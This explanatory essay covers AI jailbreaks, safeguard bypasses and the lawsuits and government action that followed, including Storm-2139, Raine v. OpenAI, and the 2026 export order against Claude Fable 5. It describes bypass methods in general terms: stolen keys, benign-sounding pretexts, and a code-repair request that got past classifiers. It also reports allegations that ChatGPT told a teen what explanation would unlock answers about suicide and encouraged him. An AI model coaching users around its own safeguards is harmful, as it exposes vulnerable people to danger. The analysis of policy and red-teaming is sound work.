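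The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that Raschka ranked first, to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A clever prompt or a deleted filter can't recover knowledge that the model never acquired. If other developers did the same and it worked well, open models would be a worse substitute for jailbroken closed models, and jailbreaks of closed models would become more valuable to attackers.

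The approach has worked only modestly so far. Kimi's predecessor scored 33% on the same test, so the new model kept more than 80% of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it wants programmers to use. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing material back in. The same approach might work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from everyday work, but Kimi's hacking score can't show whether it would.

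Convenience also matters more than the argument implies. The biggest open models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent it. They would also have to find a copy without safeguards. Pasting a jailbreak into an app they already use takes a minute. A serious group will put up with the extra work, and may prefer an open model for secrecy. An extra evening of setting up software could be enough to make an impulsive teenager drop the idea. Services such as Luciferus, the subscription tool that Sophos found on a hacking forum, are reducing this difference by selling access to people who don't want to do the work themselves.

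## Responsibility in court: Raine v. OpenAI and Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

People were selling ready-made bypasses well before Luciferus appeared, and in December 2024 Microsoft sued one such group, Storm-2139, for getting round its safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. They blame OpenAI, which built the chatbot's safeguards.

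### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service. In a federal court in Virginia, it accused ten people it could not yet name of using customers' stolen access keys to reach the models, bypassing the safeguards and reselling the access. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. It says some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them at several levels of service, and the buyers made images. Many of the images were sexual, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

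Stolen keys make account bans much less useful. Closing the account cuts off an innocent customer, and the thief moves on to another key.

In February 2025 Microsoft widened the suit by naming four defendants, who live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

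Microsoft sued under the main US law against hacking, a copyright law that forbids breaking technical protections, and a law against racketeering. The stolen keys made the hacking claim fairly straightforward. A user who pays for his own account and pastes in a jailbreak would be harder to sue under the hacking law, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone who is allowed to use a computer system doesn't break that law merely by using the system for an improper purpose. The developer could still sue him for breach of contract, but banning him would cost much less.

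The court quickly let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. According to Microsoft, this disrupted the service, members began to blame one another, and some people posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. The court issued these early orders without a trial to decide whether the named people did what Microsoft alleges. All four are abroad, so Microsoft would struggle to collect damages.

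Microsoft withheld the images and the celebrities' names, which protects the victims but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much harm the group did. Open-weight image generators could already make fake nudes in 2024, so convenience was probably most of what the group's customers gained, as with Grok's users a year later.

### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

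Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it took care. To prove negligence, the family has to show that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, make both claims twice, once for the design of the model, GPT-4o, and once for a failure to warn. They say OpenAI should have warned families, among other things, how easily users can get round ChatGPT's safety features.

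The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They argue that OpenAI made this possible by relaxing its rules. Until May 2024, its guidelines called for outright refusal when a user asked for self-harm content. Days before releasing GPT-4o, the company told the model to let such users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. If that account is right, some of the answers Adam got were closer to Grok's behaviour than to a jailbreak, because OpenAI itself had loosened the safeguard.

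The lawyers also cite OpenAI's own data. Its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted a person who could help. This is probably the most damaging allegation, because OpenAI's software had already detected the danger. In a plain technical failure, the system also scored the last image Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk.

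OpenAI's testing had missed the problem as well. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. The newer test may have been harder in other ways, so conversation length might not explain the whole drop. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. It said it had learned this "over time", which doesn't establish whether it knew before April.

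The comparison with copyright is a weaker part of the case. The lawyers note that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and argue that OpenAI could have built the same block for suicide. A request for a named book is easy to recognise, and refusing it hurts nobody. A person who mentions suicide may be a novelist, a worried friend or someone in danger, and an abrupt refusal could leave someone in danger feeling more alone. OpenAI had other options, though, such as having trained staff review an account with hundreds of flagged messages.

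### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy that was "not caused by ChatGPT" and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that, by his own account, Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide on a website and another AI service, and had asked people around him for help without success.

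The company further argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid people to bypass its protective measures, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. OpenAI said he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* that the company attributed the death, to the extent that anything "caused" it, to his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI also relied on a clause in its terms that limits its liability, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

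Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work. He added that OpenAI had no explanation for its chatbot's part in the last hours of Adam's life.

Each side accuses the other of giving an incomplete account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The two sides' figures are compatible, because ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times and still have given dangerous answers in between. A jury might take those referrals as evidence of care, or as evidence that the system detected an emergency each time and continued the conversation.

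The contract arguments look weak in a case like this. A minor in California can usually cancel a contract, and the state's courts generally don't let a manufacturer use its terms to escape strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer. The same facts may still help OpenAI on the question of who caused the death.

No jury has heard the Raine case. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy signed the Superior Court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that puts Raine and similar suits from several counties before one court in San Francisco. The order covered twelve cases, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could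 last for years. Microsoft, which sued Storm-2139 for defeating its safeguards, is a defendant in some of the suits.

### Misuse or a foreseeable defect

Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Misuse therefore clears the manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes because they know that crashes happen. When both sides are at fault, a jury can divide the blame and reduce the damages.

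OpenAI's terms prohibit users from bypassing its safeguards, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could foresee a bypass. By 2025 the company had also spent more than two years blocking DAN and its successors.

But if every foreseeable bypass were a defect, every chat model on the market would be defective, since no developer can stop all jailbreaks. The second test avoids this result by weighing risks against benefits. Courts consider whether a safer design was available, what it would have cost and how much it would have hurt other users. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the manufacturer once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury. If the plaintiffs showed this, OpenAI would have to defend its design choices with evidence.

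The developer's responsibility depends heavily on how hard the bypass was. If a specialist spends seven hours building a new universal jailbreak, "misuse" is a fair description, and it is difficult to say what more the developer should have done. But if a distressed teenager gets the same result with an excuse any child might try, the safeguard does not work for the people who most need it. The family's case would be stronger still if OpenAI's records showed that other users had regularly done the same thing.

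It also matters who thought of the bypass. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT itself had told Adam what kind of explanation would allow it to answer. A jury that believes this report probably won't accept that he tricked the system. OpenAI would have a better argument if the transcripts show that he kept rewording requests after firm refusals.

The length of time a published jailbreak keeps working could become evidence in court. A developer can say it acted reasonably if it blocks a method within a week after it appears on Reddit, but would have much more trouble explaining a prompt that still worked after 240 days online, as one did in 2023. Publication makes a bypass easier to foresee, so it can increase the developer's responsibility even as it helps more people cause harm. The public accounts of Adam's case don't suggest that he copied a jailbreak from a forum.

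Two other disputes could decide the case before a jury gets that far. One is whether a chatbot is a product at all, since strict liability traditionally covers goods, not services or ideas. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the suits as an attempt to apply familiar legal doctrines to a new kind of harm. The other dispute is whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let a similar suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. The ruling is encouraging for the Raines, but it doesn't bind a California state court.

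The other dispute is about causation. The family has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, and courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act that relieves others of responsibility. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no legal duty to send a suicidal man to a professional. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot should not have a heavier duty than a pastor. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous information and encouragement. If it did, their case is quite different from one about a counsellor who failed to recognise the danger and refer someone for help.

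Uplift, the information a chatbot adds to what a person could find elsewhere, is a poor measure of the alleged harm in this case. ChatGPT may have added little if Adam found the same information on a website, but his parents' main complaint is that it encouraged and isolated him for months, which a website doesn't do. A developer could contribute to a death even if its chatbot gave no more information than a search engine.

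### When users harm other people

Holding a developer responsible is harder when a user attacks someone else. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI. The company asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

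The families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Canada have a stronger answer to that defence. They allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police, according to Edelson PC (2026), which also represents them. Altman apologised publicly in the week before they sued. Even so, American law generally avoids holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions, as Loyola Law School professor Colin Doyle pointed out in LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*.

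In October 2025 an 18-year-old in Wales murdered his mother after asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek which of two household objects would make the better weapon. He got past its initial refusal by giving a false reason for asking. The answer can hardly have made him more dangerous, because he already had both objects in mind. He is criminally responsible for the murder whatever the chatbot told him. A civil suit against the developer would have to show that the answer made a difference, which looks very difficult here.

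### The states sue over safety claims

State governments have brought an easier case than the families. They accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about safety, so they may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. If the safeguards are easy to bypass, that is evidence that the company's promises were false. OpenAI also has a much harder time defending itself by saying that the user broke the rules, because the customer bought the product relying on those promises.

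Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing what OpenAI tells parents about its controls. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On October 14 eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and point out that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

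Texas then sued OpenAI on October 23. It wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, and a rule that OpenAI may not release a new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has passed its safeguards. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. These details come from Hetzscholdt's (2026) *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims*, an analysis he had ChatGPT write.

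According to the same analysis, the state's case is weakened by its partial reliance on a child safety law that mostly covers services where users have profiles and see one another's posts. A private chat with ChatGPT doesn't obviously fit that description. The objection seems sound, although it comes from the defendant's own product. It doesn't affect the state's other claim, under its general law against deceptive trade practices.

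Suits over safety claims also give developers a reason to promise less, since that is the easiest way to avoid such suits. This would be an improvement if companies replaced vague assurances with honest figures for how often their safeguards fail, but a loss if they published nothing.

### Whether liability discourages record-keeping

The plaintiffs built much of these cases from what OpenAI had recorded or published. The Raines use its moderation scores, test results and blog post about long conversations, and the Canadian families use its staff's discussions. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should flag less, test less and put fewer worries in writing. Developers would then learn about flaws later, and users would stay exposed for longer. Reports from outside researchers create the same legal risk, since plaintiffs can later use them to prove that the developer knew about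 a flaw.

The law already limits this incentive. California's duty to warn covers dangers that were "known or knowable", and negligence covers what a reasonable company should have discovered, so a developer can't avoid liability simply by refusing to look for dangers. Courts can also punish a developer for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Records can help a defendant too. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT recommended seeking help more than 100 times depends on the same logs as the 377 flags.

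Without liability, a developer may have too little reason to fix a flaw that harms other people. Suppose a flaw does $50 million of harm to users each year and costs $10 million to fix. The company saves money by leaving the flaw alone unless it has to pay for the harm. If victims can win only by producing the company's own records, the company can avoid paying by keeping none. Under a standard based on what the company should have known, victims could win without those records. Even if they recovered only 40% of their losses, ignoring the flaw would cost the company $20 million a year, twice the price of the repair.

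Real companies can't estimate these amounts so precisely, and bad publicity gives them a reason to act even without a lawsuit. OpenAI announced plans for parental controls soon after the Raines sued, long before any court could have ordered such controls. The suit and the press coverage came at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, partly because such evidence might discourage companies from making repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 not to apply it to strict liability, reasoning that a mass manufacturer would make the repair anyway. The Raines could therefore cite OpenAI's later improvements at a trial of their strict liability claims. Neither rule excludes a report that the company received before the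 injury.

Lawmakers could partly protect such reports. Many US states keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors out of malpractice trials so that doctors can speak frankly. Patients can still use the medical records. A similar rule for AI could shield engineers' discussions of a flaw but leave the chat logs and the date of the first report available to the court. Shielding the date would go too far, because a family would then struggle to prove that the developer had known about a bypass for months.

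So far the lawsuits haven't stopped OpenAI from publishing unflattering results. Its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, eleven months after the Raines sued, included the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks and the model's lower score on gore. That is some reassurance about what the company publishes, but it is much harder to know what its staff now leave out of their internal messages.

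## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

The US government took less than a day to react to a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, much faster than the courts can act. On June 12, 2026, it barred the company from giving any foreign national access to the model, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. Nobody had published the bypass, and the available evidence suggests that it produced nothing that weaker models couldn't.

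### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed a jailbreak almost immediately and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Officials acted on a different finding.

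On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. Amazon would not discuss the calls, but Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found the bypass.

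Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, less than four days after its release.

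The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, apparently wanted Americans to lose access too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the company could not keep the model available under such a ban, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a reporter's post on Backlist.

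### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the White House's AI "czar", made the fullest public argument for the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post of June 13. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken the safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos's hacking ability. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined. Sacks, an ally of the administration, said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, but his account is not an official finding.

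He is right about the model's ability. Anthropic's model card, a technical report published with the release, describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable public model. The test left out some of the browser's defences, but the gap between the models is still large. The UK AI Security Institute also judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them.

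When Fable 5's classifiers block a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 helps hackers no more than Opus 4.8 does, but this is true only if the classifiers work. A jailbreak that disabled them could have raised a user's success rate on the Firefox test about tenfold, so officials had good reason to take a report of such a jailbreak seriously.

US officials may have had other reasons for the order. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* relays a report by The Economist on how Mythos performed against the National Security Agency's systems. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

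Lutnick's letter to Amodei gave a related reason, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Both descriptions can be right, because Lutnick could name a kind of danger without giving evidence for it.

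Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. One told Politico the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the initial call.

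Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked, but it is much less clear whether it refused to fix the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amodei argued in calls that day that Amazon's bypass was narrow, so he must have learned roughly what it was before the order took effect. But the fix that the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks to arrive. Anthropic could not have produced it in 90 minutes, so "fix it or withdraw it" meant withdrawing it, at least temporarily.

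Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses the models. Less than 24 hours passed between Amazon's call and the order, so any check of this particular bypass must have been quick, though the government had tested Fable 5 before its release.

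According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and later agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has summarised their view fairly, it is awkward for Kessler, because the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the order had treated as broken.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, described the bypass as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws that were already public. Anthropic said other available models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

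Anthropic also showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders to report security flaws. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got past the safeguards with a routine request to repair the code and then did several more steps by hand.

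Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and check that it works. She thinks removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. She was criticising the Commerce Department, which she advises as a member of one of its technical committees.

Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs. These may well be the same code, because an obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent. An official who sees such a script as a weapon is partly right, and so is a programmer who sees it as a test.

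Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model tested, including the small and fairly old Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The documented uplift was therefore close to zero, because a hacker could have got the same results from a model that the government had left online.

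This is good evidence of what the bypass produced, but weaker evidence of what it could have produced. To test whether the technique reached Mythos-level ability, someone would have to use it on code hard enough that Mythos 5 succeeds and Opus 4.8 fails. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it doesn't describe a test of that kind.

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking ability. Neither Moussouris's reading nor Anthropic's tests support this, and the government has published no evidence for it. The available evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or an expert it chose.

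### The security experts' letter

On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories that day, among them security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. Two days later there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The signatories argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an attack capability. They also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

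That understates Mythos 5's abilities, given its results on the Firefox test. The UK institute also found that it outperformed GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested, on expert-level hacking tasks. The signatories were more credible about code review, since most of them do this work or manage people who do. But Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is poor evidence of what Amazon found, though it is strong evidence of what defenders need.

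### Had anyone found a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That seems to conflict with the UK institute's quick success against the model. CNAS described that success two weeks later, citing Anthropic's model card.

The card quotes the institute's findings, which are more limited than CNAS's summary suggests. The testers' first jailbreak got answers only to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but only sometimes, and they could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably. CNAS did not mention either limit.

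Anthropic's claim also depends on its definition of a universal jailbreak, which in the card is one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. The company's test tasks include writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, and some require long exchanges with the model. A method that gets the model to answer questions but can't reliably get it to finish such a task doesn't meet that definition. Under CNAS's looser definition, the institute's jailbreak for single questions may well have been universal.

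Anthropic's statement was literally accurate but more reassuring than the test results justified. It named the UK institute among the organisations that had tested Fable 5, but did not mention that the institute had got partway to a universal jailbreak and was still working on it when the model came out. A reader who saw only the statement would have assumed that the institute had failed to find one.

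Anthropic was more candid in the model card, where it wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's partial success after about two days roughly fits that. The institute warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Comparing those two days with the six hours it spent on GPT-5.5 therefore can't show which model had better safeguards.

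Other tests in the card suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were unusually strong. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards. A public bounty competition tested very similar safeguards, but on Opus 4.8. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found only two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. However, they could not use heavily automated methods, which a serious attacker would use.

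The institute's result was a better reason for concern than Amazon's report because it was broader and involved plainly malicious requests. It was in a public document from the day of the release, but none of the officials' published complaints mentions it.

### The export law behind the order

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department fairly often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

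Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

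It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an "export". Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's files. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that export controls did not cover remote use of software, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. As Mayer Brown points out, the bill suggests that lawmakers thought the department did not yet have this power.

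Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, quickly sued to overturn the order. Anthropic itself complied. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, and a company hoping to negotiate had little to gain from fighting the department in court.

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies.

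Kessler told the House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He was talking about the State, Defense and Energy departments' approval of licence applications, so his testimony doesn't settle whether the 2018 law required public notice before the department restricted an emerging technology.

### Why only Anthropic?

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security notes that some people suspected the June order was part of the same dispute, but Sacks denied it.

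Another explanation, which an administration official gave Axios, is that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. This is at least consistent with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners, reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had no reason to slow down its main competitor.

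But unlike OpenAI, which got a request before its release, Anthropic got an order after Fable 5 was out. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government several times that the model was coming on June 9, and that nobody objected. The bad relationship between the two may not have caused the order, but it probably made it harder to settle the matter quietly. Each side accused the other of not engaging seriously, and officials told Fox Business that they had lost trust in the company.

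### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials in Washington on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5 even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the main worry was who might use the models, because the government knew every organisation on the list but could not know who would use Fable 5.

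The department withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

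Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will quickly notify officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes independently. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

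The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier, which almost always blocks Amazon's technique but also produces more false positives. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the reported technique, but the additional false positives suggest she was right about the effect on defenders.

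The new classifier's security benefit is doubtful. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, which takes over the blocked requests, could identify the same flaws. Users blocked by Fable 5 may therefore get much the same help from the older model. The classifier would matter more if the same technique also worked on harder code, but nobody outside the talks knows whether the government had evidence of that.

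During the shutdown, Myle reported in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the administration insisted on a model with no jailbreaks at all, which security researchers called technically impossible. Sacks had asked Anthropic only to fix the jailbreak that Amazon reported. The outcome fits his version, since the government accepted a classifier aimed at a single technique. If officials did demand complete resistance, they dropped that demand within weeks.

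No developer can block every jailbreak, so a government that applied a zero-jailbreak rule to everyone would have to shut down every major chatbot, including those its own agencies use. If it applied the rule to only one company, it would be choosing which company to shut down. Anthropic warned that even a ban on models with narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

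### What the order protected and what it cost

Going by the published evidence, the order protected very little. The flaws in Amazon's report were minor or artificial, and people could find them with other models. Amazon gave its findings to the government rather than posting them on a forum, so the public had no working method to copy. Anthropic described the technique in general terms in its June 12 statement, but users had a few hours at most to try it before they lost the model that evening, and they got the model back only after the repair.

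Officials did not have all this evidence on the Friday afternoon. A credible company had warned them about a model with exceptional hacking ability, and they could not be sure how far the bypass went. Even a small chance that it defeated all the model's safeguards might have justified taking Fable 5 down over a weekend while CAISI checked, because a few days without a chatbot is a tolerable loss compared with that risk.

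That argument is enough to defend the first weekend of the shutdown, but it got weaker each day the model stayed offline and doesn't justify the remaining two weeks or so. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to a few public models could have repeated Anthropic's comparison fairly quickly. If the government ran it and got the same result, it had little reason to keep the controls until June 30. If it got a different result, it could have told Congress without revealing the technique.

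The order mostly harmed people who defend computer systems. It also covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon's bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so the organisations in Project Glasswing lost a tool they were using to find flaws before attackers did. Parts of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lost it too, although the agency may have kept access to earlier versions, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026).

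Allied countries lost the models without warning. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened their cyber capabilities and created uncertainty in the industry. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over American models as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to develop its own AI. That reaction could outlast the order by years. A hospital or bank that builds its systems on an American model now has to plan for the possibility that the US government will switch it off.

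Attackers also lost access to Fable 5, but this affected them less than defenders because its classifiers already blocked most of what they would want and they could still use open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7. Moussouris expects foreign and open models to match Mythos within months. She has seen a similar mistake before. A 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it accidentally restricted the reporting of security flaws, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for defenders.

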